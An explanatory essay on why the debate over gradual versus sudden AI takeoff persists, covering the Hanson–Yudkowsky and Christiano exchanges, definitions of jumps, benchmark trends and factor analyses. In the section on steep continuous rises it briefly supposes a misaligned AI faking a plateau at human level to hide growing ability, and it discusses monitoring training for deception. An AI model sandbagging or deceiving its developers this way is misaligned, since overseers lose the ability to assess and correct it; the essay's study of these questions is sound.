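# Why the disagreement over gradual or sudden AI progress persists

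## The dispute and the people in it

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers and forecasters have argued since 2008 about how that period will look to the people living through it. The continuity view is that slightly weaker versions will precede each large step in AI ability, so that trends give warning. The discontinuity view is that some decisive step will put AI far above what earlier trends implied. Other texts call the first view slow or soft takeoff and the second fast or hard takeoff. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* calls them gradualism and catastrophism.

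How people should prepare depends on who is right, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. If AI improves gradually and visibly, developers can test systems that fall a little short of human ability and learn from what goes wrong, and governments have time to act. The drawback is a messy competition among states and companies, with nobody in control. If the change comes suddenly, the methods for keeping an AI safe have to be ready beforehand, and nobody will have tested them on an AI that powerful.

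The debate often refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, though authors set the bar differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Forecast dates depend heavily on the definition. In a 2023 survey that the study cites, the median expert date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work.

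Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. "Foom" is slang for a very rapid version of it. A crux is a belief that someone could not change without also changing their conclusion. Paul Christiano, the best-known recent defender of the continuity view, gives one of his cruxes in a short 2018 post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*. He writes that he would probably expect a fast takeoff if the AI just short of AGI turned out to be of little use.

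### From 2008 to 2026

In his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), traces the idea of runaway self-improvement to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. The argument over how it would unfold began in earnest in 2008, when Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, traded posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, first in June and then at length from November. They debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in 2011, and MIRI collected the whole exchange in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

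Hanson opened the November round by describing an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

Hanson concluded that AI would arrive as farming and industry did, through many contributors who build on each other's work, and that no small team working in a basement would take over the world. He restated his wider forecast in a later post, quoted in the critical reply *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He wrote that some time in the next few centuries the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which it may double every few months or faster. He puts the present doubling time at fifteen years.

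Yudkowsky concluded that one project would cross a threshold of intelligence before any other, and that its AI would then improve itself far beyond human ability. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thought in 2008 that the process might take a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting, but not decades.

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be brain emulations, that is, computer models made by scanning actual human brains. Machine learning moved much faster than brain scanning did, and the defence of gradual progress passed to Christiano. He is a researcher with a doctorate in learning theory who had run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and by 2021 worked at the Alignment Research Center, according to the introduction to his interview with Filan (2021). (Alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with human interests.)

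In *Takeoff speeds*, published on 24 February 2018, Christiano made the testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He expects weaker AI systems to have already transformed the world by the time anyone builds powerful AGI. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

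Yudkowsky answered on 14 September 2021 by commenting on *Takeoff speeds* live and almost line by line, before he and Christiano talked directly. MIRI (2021) released the transcript on 22 November. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky objects to Christiano's description of the opposing camp as people who expect growth to jump from 3% a year to 3000%. He mainly expects the economy to grow at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone, without any year of spectacular growth before that.

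By October 2026 the question was still open. Sarma and colleagues name the speed of capability gain as one of three cruxes in forecasting AGI, along with whether current approaches can get there and how quickly its effects will spread. They add that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. (Language models drafted most of their text and researchers checked it, so it serves better as a survey of the discussion than as fresh evidence.)

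Researchers have more to measure now than they did in 2008. The reading list for *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a show from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It also includes time horizons from the evaluation group METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Another item is about whether a model called Mythos made employees of its developer, Anthropic, four times as productive.

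### Speed, continuity and concentration

People disagree about how fast AI progress will be, whether it will break from the earlier trend, and whether one project will pull far ahead of the others. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others, but people often treat them as one, probably because the most famous scenario answers all three at once. In that scenario, a single laboratory's AI begins to rewrite itself, breaks from the trend within days and leaves every competitor behind.

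Progress is gradual if its curve has no jumps, but the curve can still be steep. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than its neighbours. The essay discusses a model that Tom Davidson wrote for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. He estimates that this would take about three years without any sudden jump in progress, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

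Christiano's test is similar. A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. Alexander puts the present doubling time of world output at about 25 years, or just under 3% growth a year. The "slow" takeoff of the 2018 essay therefore includes a period of growth more than six times as fast as today's. The textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, warns that slow takeoff is by no means slow.

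Christiano went further and wrote that slower takeoff means faster progress, since AI would have large effects sooner. Yudkowsky thought this was a trick of presentation. He replied that it holds only if one treats the date at which superintelligence comes within reach as fixed, and that this date depends on what one believes about how AI improves. It is safest to check what any claim about a slow takeoff is comparing it with.

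A break in the trend need not put one project in control of the world. The best example comes from Hanson, who conceded in 2011 that brain emulation could produce a sharp threshold. An emulation does not work at all until it is right, and then it works as well as the person whose brain it copies. Who gains from the jump depends on which part of the technology comes last. If it is the scanning, Hanson expects a big consortium to form and carry out the final scan. If it is the modelling of brain cells, the timing is harder to foresee and the result more disruptive. And if computers are already cheap by then, whoever succeeds first can run a great many copies at once.

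Concentration can also arise with no break at all. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and that ability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year for both. The leader is then ahead by a factor of about 1.4. Let progress speed up smoothly until ability doubles every month, with the lead still at six months, and the factor is 64. Both projects have followed the same unbroken curve. (This assumes that the rival cannot copy or steal the leader's work, which would shorten the lead.)

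In a post of 16 November 2008, Hanson listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead is larger when early wins help to secure later ones or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and smaller when information leaks or competitors share standards. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own, though he complained that Hanson should have titled the post "Local vs. Global Takeoff". The most important addition was what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. On this question, they agreed about most of the relevant causes but disagreed about which would dominate.

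Once the questions are separated, the positions look less like opposite ends of a single scale. Yudkowsky expects a sudden break and expects one project to benefit from it. Christiano expects growth to become extremely fast eventually, and expects to see it coming. Hanson is harder to place. He predicts an economy that doubles every few months, which would be a drastic change from every growth rate on record, but he mainly rejects the idea that a small group gets there alone.

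### How far an observation should move opinion

The two sides largely agree on the facts, and most facts can be made to fit both views with some effort, so checking whether a fact fits one view helps little. It is more useful to ask how many times more probable the observation is under one view than under the other, which is called the likelihood ratio.

Suppose an observation has a probability of 0.8 if the discontinuity view is right and 0.4 if the continuity view is right. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.4, or 2. Someone who began at even odds multiplies those odds by the ratio:

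$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{0.8}{0.4} = \frac{2}{1}$$

If the evidence doubles the odds of the discontinuity view, someone who began at even odds should now give it a probability of two thirds. Someone who began where Christiano stood, with a one in three chance of a fast takeoff, should now give it one half. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but they still disagree.

An observation supports one view over the other only if it is more probable on that view. If it had a probability of 0.8 on both views, the ratio would be 1 and nobody should become more confident in either. A year of ordinary economic growth is close to this case, because Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its trend until the end, and Christiano also expects ordinary years before the four-year doubling begins.

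Likelihood ratios from separate observations multiply only if the observations are independent. Two independent observations, each with a ratio of 2, move even odds to 4 to 1. When one improved model raises the scores on five similar tests, the results are much closer to one observation than to five.

### The disagreements underneath

The arithmetic is easy, but people with different background beliefs will replace the 0.8 and the 0.4 with different numbers.

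One such belief is about what counts as a jump. Yudkowsky grants that some part of any development was continuous on some measure, but says that the things people care about can still jump, so whether progress looks gradual depends heavily on who chooses the measure and whether they choose it in advance. Another is about whether intelligence is a single core ability that carries over to almost everything or a large stock of skills that a system has to acquire piece by piece.

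People also draw on different past cases. Christiano looks to the Industrial Revolution, chess programs and ships, while Yudkowsky looks to nuclear weapons, the first aeroplane and the human species. A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate, and Alexander uses an old joke, "reference class tennis", to describe trading such analogies. A related idea is lumpiness, or how much of total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. A jump would not be surprising in a field where one insight can be worth ten years of ordinary work.

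The two sides also disagree about whether to forecast from trends or from causes. In 2008 Hanson estimated future growth from past growth rates. Yudkowsky told him that he was drawing the wrong graph and should compare the effort put into improvement with the results, because an AI that improves itself changes the effort. Hanson's method is trend extrapolation, which extends a measured curve, while Yudkowsky's leads to a mechanistic model, a forecast built from assumed causes.

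The remaining disagreement is over whether current systems lead to AGI at all. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel doubted that they do in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, arguing that they still lack the core of learning an actual AGI must have. If he is right, even a perfectly smooth curve for today's models is little evidence about takeoff, because it doesn't yet include the kind of system that would become AGI.

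## What counts as a jump: definitions and measurement

People who disagree about whether AI progress will jump often mean different things by "jump". Some mean that the change happens quickly, while others mean that progress departs from its earlier trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how writers moved from calling progress fast or slow to calling it continuous or discontinuous.

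### The competing definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by clock time in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Daniel Kokotajlo, who compared this scheme with Christiano's for the research group AI Impacts, says the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are usually ambiguous. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, says the same of AGI and superintelligence, the terms that mark a takeoff's start and end. She says people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a milder version of it, which makes their takeoffs look longer. She would rather ask how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, the world makes per calendar year once AI can do all the scientists' thinking.

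Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. This avoids the vague end points because economists already estimate output. The test also extends to other periods, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, so it can be tried on the past. Kokotajlo looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled over a period four times as long. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period with sparse records.

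However, AI can improve smoothly and still fail the test, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out, because AI may be too small a part of the economy to matter until just before it dominates. A reply to that post works out when this happens. Suppose that human output is fixed at 1 and that AI output, $a$, can replace it perfectly and multiplies by $g$ every year. Total output first doubles within a year when

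$$1 + ga = 2(1 + a), \quad \text{so} \quad a = \frac{1}{g-2}$$

If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output equals human output. Total output has then roughly doubled over the previous four years, with ordinary growth making up the small shortfall, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. AI has then added about 12% to total output over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output has grown at a constant rate throughout.

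Slow adoption has a similar effect. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep AI out of most of the economy until the end, and Christiano grants part of this. In their 2021 exchange, Christiano thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day become willing.

Kulveit (2022), in *Continuity Assumptions*, distinguishes a true step from a very steep rise. A step function changes from one value to another with nothing in between. A steep continuous curve looks the same from a distance, but it passes through every value in between. If AI progress is continuous, intermediate systems would exist at some point, such as one that tries to deceive its developers and is bad at it. Measurements alone cannot show whether a step or a steep rise has occurred, because there is always a gap between one reading and the next. A developer who saves copies of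 a model throughout training can make that gap very small, but outsiders see only the released models.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, put a case to Kulveit that shows how much these definitions differ. An AI progresses smoothly from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence over 24 hours. This is continuous by Kulveit's definition and fast by Bostrom's. It is also fast by Christiano's, unless the economy had doubled over some four-year period beforehand.

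### Level jumps and slope breaks

A jump can also be measured against the trend before it. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* does this in years of progress at the previous rate, which makes it possible to compare cotton gins with rockets:

$$\text{level jump (years)} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{value expected from the earlier trend}}{\text{earlier gain per year}}$$

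In the group's example, a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and was growing by 2 a year, so on trend it would be 610 today. A new development raises it to 800. That is 190 above the trend, a jump of 95 years at the earlier rate. The researchers call a jump "substantial" if it is at least ten years and "large" if it is at least a hundred.

If an index of AI ability gains 15 points a year and then rises 10 points above its trend overnight, the level jump is 10 divided by 15, or about eight months of progress. A substantial jump would require a rise of 150 points at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been climbing at about this rate, and Epoch AI's figures show a gain of roughly 41 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Repeating that entire gain overnight would be a jump of less than three years, well short of the ten-year threshold. AI Impacts set its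 thresholds for technologies with long records, and a jump far below them could still ruin the plans of anyone preparing for AI.

A slope break is a lasting change in the rate of progress. For example, the yearly gain might double from 15 points to 30 without any overnight jump. Starting from 150 points, the possibilities compare as follows.

| Time since the change | Old trend | Level jump of 10 points | Slope break to 30 points a year |
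|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 160 | 150 |
| 8 months | 160 | 170 | 170 |
| 1 year | 165 | 175 | 180 |
| 2 years | 180 | 190 | 210 |

Someone whose only reading comes after eight months could not tell the level jump from the slope break. Afterwards they separate quickly. The level jump stays worth eight months of progress at the old rate, while the slope break puts the index a full year ahead after one year and two years ahead after two. A slope break is easier to see coming, but it changes the outcome more if it lasts. (METR's finding that time horizons have doubled faster since 2024 is a claim about slope.)

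How often people measure progress also affects what counts as a jump. AI Impacts treats a single surprising data point as a discontinuity and accepts a faster trend only after two in a row. When measurements are sparse, the group can therefore record a shift to faster progress as a jump.

The size of a jump also depends on how fast the field was progressing before it. In its list of altitude records, AI Impacts (2015) counts the balloon that reached 4,000 metres in 1784 as a jump of 1,032 years. Pellets that travelled 864,000 kilometres from Earth in 1957 count as a jump of only 35 years, because the trend was already steep by then. In a field that moves as fast as AI, an enormous advance can therefore count as a small jump. If a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress at once, that counts as no jump, because the field has only returned to its trend.

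Researchers also have to decide what shape the earlier trend had. Suppose a quantity goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 in successive years and then reaches 64 the next year. If the trend is exponential, the quantity has doubled twice in one year instead of once, which is a jump of one year. If the trend is a straight line from 1 to 16, the quantity had been rising by 3.75 a year, and reaching 64 is a jump of nearly twelve years. AI Impacts leaves the choice to the researcher's judgment and leans towards exponentials in ambiguous cases. It calls a jump robust only when a researcher judges that there was a clear trend to depart from.

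### The choice of scale and time axis

The scale of a test can create a jump where the underlying ability has none. Suppose that a hidden ability $x$ rises by exactly one unit a year, from −3 to 2, and that the chance of passing a test follows the logistic curve

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The pass rates are then about 5, 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88%. A forecaster who extends the line from the first two readings expects 19% and gets 27%, a level jump of about a year's progress at the earlier rate. The yearly gain then grows to 23 points before shrinking again, even though the ability itself improves at a steady pace throughout.

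A test can just as easily hide a jump. If the same ability rose overnight from 5 to 8, equivalent to three years of progress, the pass rate would go from 99.3% to 99.97%, and most people would attribute the difference to noise.

Progress looks steeper when it is measured on tasks with many steps. If a job needs ten steps in a row to succeed, a system that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 11% of jobs. At 90% per step it finishes 35%, and at 99% it finishes 90%. *takes on takeoff*, a forum post that sorts the possible sources of discontinuity, accepts the general point that continuous changes in computing power or investment can produce jumps in downstream results.

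Nobody observes the hidden ability, and stretching its scale differently would change the curve but fit the same pass rates equally well. We therefore can't assume that the hidden ability is the real thing and the pass rate a distortion of it. The pass rate is also often what matters in practice. An employer wants to know whether the ten-step job gets done, and an attacker needs every step of the attack to work.

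The choice of horizontal axis raises the same difficulty. Kulveit observes that the jump made by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, is much smaller if one plots ability against the effort spent on learning instead of the date. Christiano similarly says that the Go jump came when a large laboratory took over a problem on which individual programmers had been setting the records, and that it equaled a few years of progress. He expects no repeat with AGI, because by then the industry will have invested trillions and nobody will be able to multiply the spending suddenly.

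That reply depends on where the money goes. Yudkowsky answers that the decisive prototype could come from an area where few others have invested, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did when most transport spending went elsewhere. Progress that rises smoothly with spending is reassuring only if spending also rises smoothly on the approach that turns out to matter.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the capabilities index in 2026

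Two measures of the same model gave very different impressions in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, by the foundation's revised figures. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

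Astra is only slightly above the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI reports that the top score rose from 150, for GPT-5 in August 2025, to 167 for Astra, and it estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Extending that trend from GPT-5 gives about 165. Astra scored about two points higher, a jump in level equal to roughly seven weeks of progress at the trend rate, which is small enough to be measurement error.

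The size of the ARC-AGI-3 rise also depends on the test conditions. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness (the software that connects the model to the games) that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW did so too, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison. Even on the standard harness, Astra's score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the tester selects.

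The March and September figures also omit an intermediate score. ARC Prize scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July, so the best score rose by about 7.4 points a month from March to July. At that rate, Astra's further 32.5 points would have taken more than four months. They took about six weeks, so Astra's level jump is about three months.

On the logistic scale, even that disappears. The hidden ability rises by about 1.1 units a month up to July and about 1.0 a month from July to September. This is weak evidence, because two intervals are too few to establish a trend, and an ARC-AGI-3 score also reflects how many actions the player needed, so it is not a plain pass rate. The earlier rise from 0.5% to 30% may be more surprising, but the benchmark was new, so there was no earlier trend to compare it with.

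Scores on this benchmark may move so steeply because performance on each game tends to be all-or-nothing. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more actions than people even in games they could solve, but it found that a model that has understood a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a human. If many of the games demand a similar level of understanding, a modest improvement will be enough for a model to understand a large share of them at once. A leap on any one test moves the broader ECI much less.

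A defender of the continuity view can say that the broad index is the better guide to general ability, while an opponent can say that the ability that matters is working out an unfamiliar environment, and that averaging hides it in the index. The scores alone cannot settle this, but they show that someone who watched only the ECI would have had little warning of what Astra could do in unfamiliar games.

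### Curves drawn afterwards and curves named in advance

Yudkowsky distrusts methods like fitting a logistic curve after the scores are in, because some measure of any development will look continuous in hindsight. The first nuclear pile in Chicago, for example, was almost critical an hour before it went critical, and calling that a precedent would have been true but useless.

The pile shows how a small change in one quantity can cause a huge change in another. Yudkowsky compares neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001, where the factor is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with the lower factor has shrunk to about 0.00005 of its starting size ($0.999^{10{,}000}$), while one with the higher factor has grown about 22,000 times. A graph of the factor would show it approaching 1 smoothly, but a person could predict the jump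 from the graph only if they already knew that the reaction grows once the factor passes 1.

Christiano answers that anyone who claims events have vindicated them must have made a prediction in advance. He offers several curves, including the computing power needed to do a fixed task, which falls as methods improve, and the quality of output for a fixed investment. For Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, he guessed that yearly revenue would rise quickly to an initial level below $10 million and then double every year.

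Yudkowsky was unimpressed by the idea of measuring overall AI progress and asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" A bet on Codex was also difficult to arrange. He said he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap within two. Christiano objected that someone whose view permits both outcomes deserves no credit when one of them surprises other people.

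Christiano is right that a curve published before the data arrive deserves credit as a real prediction, because it can fail. For example, Epoch AI estimated from data up to December 2025 that the ECI was growing by about 15 points a year. The index has kept close to that pace since, so extending the trend would have predicted it well.

The success is weaker evidence about takeoff. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that the decisive technology might begin without a big jump on existing tasks and then improve much faster on tasks that were not yet popular. A smooth index before that point is therefore about as likely on his view as on Christiano's, so it does little to decide between them. A curve would be stronger evidence if its author explained beforehand why a dangerous ability could not arrive without showing up on it.

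AI Impacts excluded metrics that someone had constructed to contain a discontinuity, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street around the time her household found a cheaper shop. A single benchmark chosen because its score rose sharply deserves some of the same suspicion. This concern applies less to ARC-AGI-3, because its designers published the test and their reasons for it months before Astra's result.

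### Whether a steep but continuous rise helps anyone

Byrnes uses his 24-hour case to argue that Kulveit's distinction makes no practical difference. In his fuller version, someone thinks of a radically new learning algorithm tomorrow and starts training a system, which reaches a preschooler's level in the first 24 hours and superintelligence in the next 24. He does not call this realistic, but argues that the curve is continuous and that its continuity helps nobody.

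Kulveit gave two replies. First, a system that can learn that fast would probably have had impressive predecessors, so the world would already look different. Second, a developer who controls the training can halt it partway if an automatic check is fast enough. Kulveit imagines developers constantly testing a model on tasks that would reveal deception. If ability is continuous, the model cannot go from very bad at deception to lethal in a single training step.

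The reply about halting is the stronger one, because developers who halt training at hour 30 have an intermediate system they can study for a month or a year, however steep the curve was. A true step would leave them no intermediate system to study. The main concern in *takes on takeoff* is whether safety methods that work before a jump still work after it, and developers can test this on a paused system of intermediate ability.

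But the benefit exists only if the check is in place beforehand, and Byrnes's inventor has no reason to install one. Kulveit suggests that an earlier, smaller disaster may have taught developers to be careful, but this is a hope about how people behave and doesn't follow from the shape of the curve. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a misaligned AI might fake a plateau at about human level until it was far stronger. Its ability would then rise continuously while its measured score stayed flat.

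Another comment in the same thread treats a rise as a jump if it happens faster than people can observe, decide and act. That time varies. An automatic monitor can stop a training run within minutes, but a company may need weeks to change its plans, and a government may need years to pass a law. A rise over 24 hours could therefore be continuous for a well-prepared laboratory and a jump for everyone else.

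Byrnes expects AI to take a year or two to go from a preschooler's level to superintelligence, and he thinks even that much time would make little difference. He expects the safety problems to have no easy solutions, and he doubts that any developer could pause while its competitors carried on.

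## Theories of intelligence: one core ability or many accumulated skills

How quickly people expect AI to improve often depends on what they think intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thinks it comes mostly from a compact general reasoning ability, so a system that acquires this ability improves in every field at once. Hanson thinks it comes mostly from accumulated content (knowledge, skills and tools) and that the architecture, the general design of the thinking system, contributes little. On his view, ability grows piece by piece, and the pieces spread from one project to another.

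### Architecture against content

Hanson's examples in 2008 included Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted tools that would help his team build better tools, and he understood what they would look like long before most people did. Yet his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. In his collected exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson concludes that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because the team's better tools did too little to increase its ability to produce more, since they didn't improve the brains of the people using them.

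Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter a huge number of everyday facts into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded from his earlier program, Eurisko, that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson summed up the lesson as "architecture is overrated" and found it reasonable. Yudkowsky replied, "Knowledge isn't being able to repeat back English statements." He proposed replacing all the English names in an AI with arbitrary symbols to see what it could still do. A chess program would play exactly as before, but he thought Cyc would keep little except some simple mathematics.

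By 2011 the disagreement had narrowed. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) says the key issue is how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. Suppose there are many such insights, and people cannot adopt them because using one means restructuring the mind. If a research team found one and built it into an AI, that AI might search for more insights more efficiently than all the other teams combined, restructure itself around the next one, and continue until it was extremely good at learning. Within weeks it could know more than the rest of the world put together. Hardware speed does not count as such an insight, since every competing team has it.

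Hanson doubts that many large insights remain. Yudkowsky had argued that the brain seems badly designed because people reliably get some simple problems wrong. Hanson answered that every mind has to trade accuracy against speed and resource use, and that cheaper computing will improve reliability without any new architecture. Yudkowsky also cited the invention of science, which brought progress in very different fields. Hanson replied that science required enough people to be in contact with each other, but didn't require any change to their brains. He added that new AI architectures usually rearrange old ones, and that most successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale.

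Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views of AI architecture also affect whether they expect one project to pull ahead. Yudkowsky, who expected that it would, argued in 2008 that AIs would have difficulty exchanging what they learned, because two AIs that each formed their own concept of an apple would effectively think in different languages. Hanson expected AI designs to converge, as designs in most technologies do, making sharing easier. In 2011 he described machines in many basements, whose owners each find a small improvement and share it, so that all the machines improve together.

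### Why the question matters less to Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky compared general reasoning to a telephone number. Someone who dials 90% of his digits correctly still does not reach him. If intelligence works this way, an almost complete design can do almost nothing, and the last correction causes a sudden jump in ability.

Christiano's objection to this step doesn't depend on Hanson's theory of intelligence. In *Takeoff speeds*, he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so he expects somebody to build a slightly worse AGI first. In 2018 he suspected that researchers could already build a universal learner, one that would reach any level of ability given enough time, and he thought nobody bothered because it would be extremely slow.

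A simple general method can still arrive gradually. Suppose one short program can do any office job, but at 1,000 times the cost of hiring a person, and that its cost halves every year. It matches human cost after about ten years. Three years before that, it costs about eight times as much as a person, which some buyers would pay for urgent work or for skills that are hard to hire. Although the program is fully general from the first day, the steady fall in cost gives people years of warning. They would not get that warning if the cost fell a thousandfold overnight.

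A system full of complicated content can also arrive suddenly, as Hanson's own example of brain emulation shows.

Hanson would therefore have to rethink much of his case if a compact architecture turned out to account for most of intelligence. Christiano could accept that and keep his forecast if partial versions are useful. He said in a 2018 discussion of his essay that Hanson's more detailed claims, such as that things are messy and have many parts, distract from the strongest part of the argument.

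The nature of intelligence still provides some evidence for Christiano's view. A system with a thousand parts of similar importance will work nearly as well if one is missing, but a system with only three may not work at all. Someone who became convinced that general reasoning depends on very few parts should therefore take the telephone-number comparison more seriously.

### Drexler's AI services

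K. Eric Drexler took the piecemeal view further in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. The collection becomes general because some services develop new ones. No single agent needs to have all the abilities or pursue its own goals across all of them.

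Drexler also argues that recursive self-improvement does not require one AI rewriting itself. People can use AI services to automate parts of AI research and then use the results to make better services. That process could become very fast, so his view does not guarantee a slow takeoff. It mainly implies that ability would be spread over many systems, most of which would have users who notice what the systems can do.

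Products built on today's language models partly resemble a collection of separate skills, because companies sell different tools for coding, search and customer service. But many of these tools often run on a single general model, and improving that model can improve all of them at once. We therefore cannot infer the number of separate abilities from the number of tools.

### Factor analyses of AI benchmark scores

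Psychologists have argued over a similar question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single underlying variable, *g*, for general intelligence. Yudkowsky cited *g* in 2011 as a reason to believe in powerful architectural insights. Researchers have since looked for an equivalent in AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

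Their usual tools are factor analysis and a close relative, principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. If there are $K$ tests and every pair has the same correlation $r$, its share of the variation is

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}$$

If five tests are unrelated, the first component accounts for 20% of the variance in scores. If they correlate at 0.71, it accounts for 77%. A large first component therefore means that the tests are highly correlated, but it doesn't explain why.

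*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) has the largest sample. Ilić and Gignac took scores from the Hugging Face model repository, removed near-duplicates and kept 591 models with results on 12 tests of commonsense reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Ilić and Gignac expected four separate abilities beneath a general one, as in a leading theory of human intelligence, but the data did not fit that structure. They found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. All the tests were verbal, and they accept that this narrow range may have inflated the general factor.

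Later studies with newer benchmarks also found a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (late 2025) found one in a principal component analysis of the data behind its capabilities index, limited to benchmarks created since 2023. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found one among the 19 models that had complete scores on five well-known benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, but they were correlated with one another.

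| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | HELM benchmark | Three factors; the largest has 33% of the variation the tests share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 65.6% of the variation |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | First component with about half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Single factor with 75% |
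| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% |

Ranking these percentages would be a mistake because they come from different methods and samples. When a sample ranges from very weak to very strong models, test scores correlate highly almost regardless of what the tests measure. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own comparison of benchmarks, in which the median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Even so, tests of different things agreed nearly as well as tests of similar things.

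### Uneven abilities beneath the common factor

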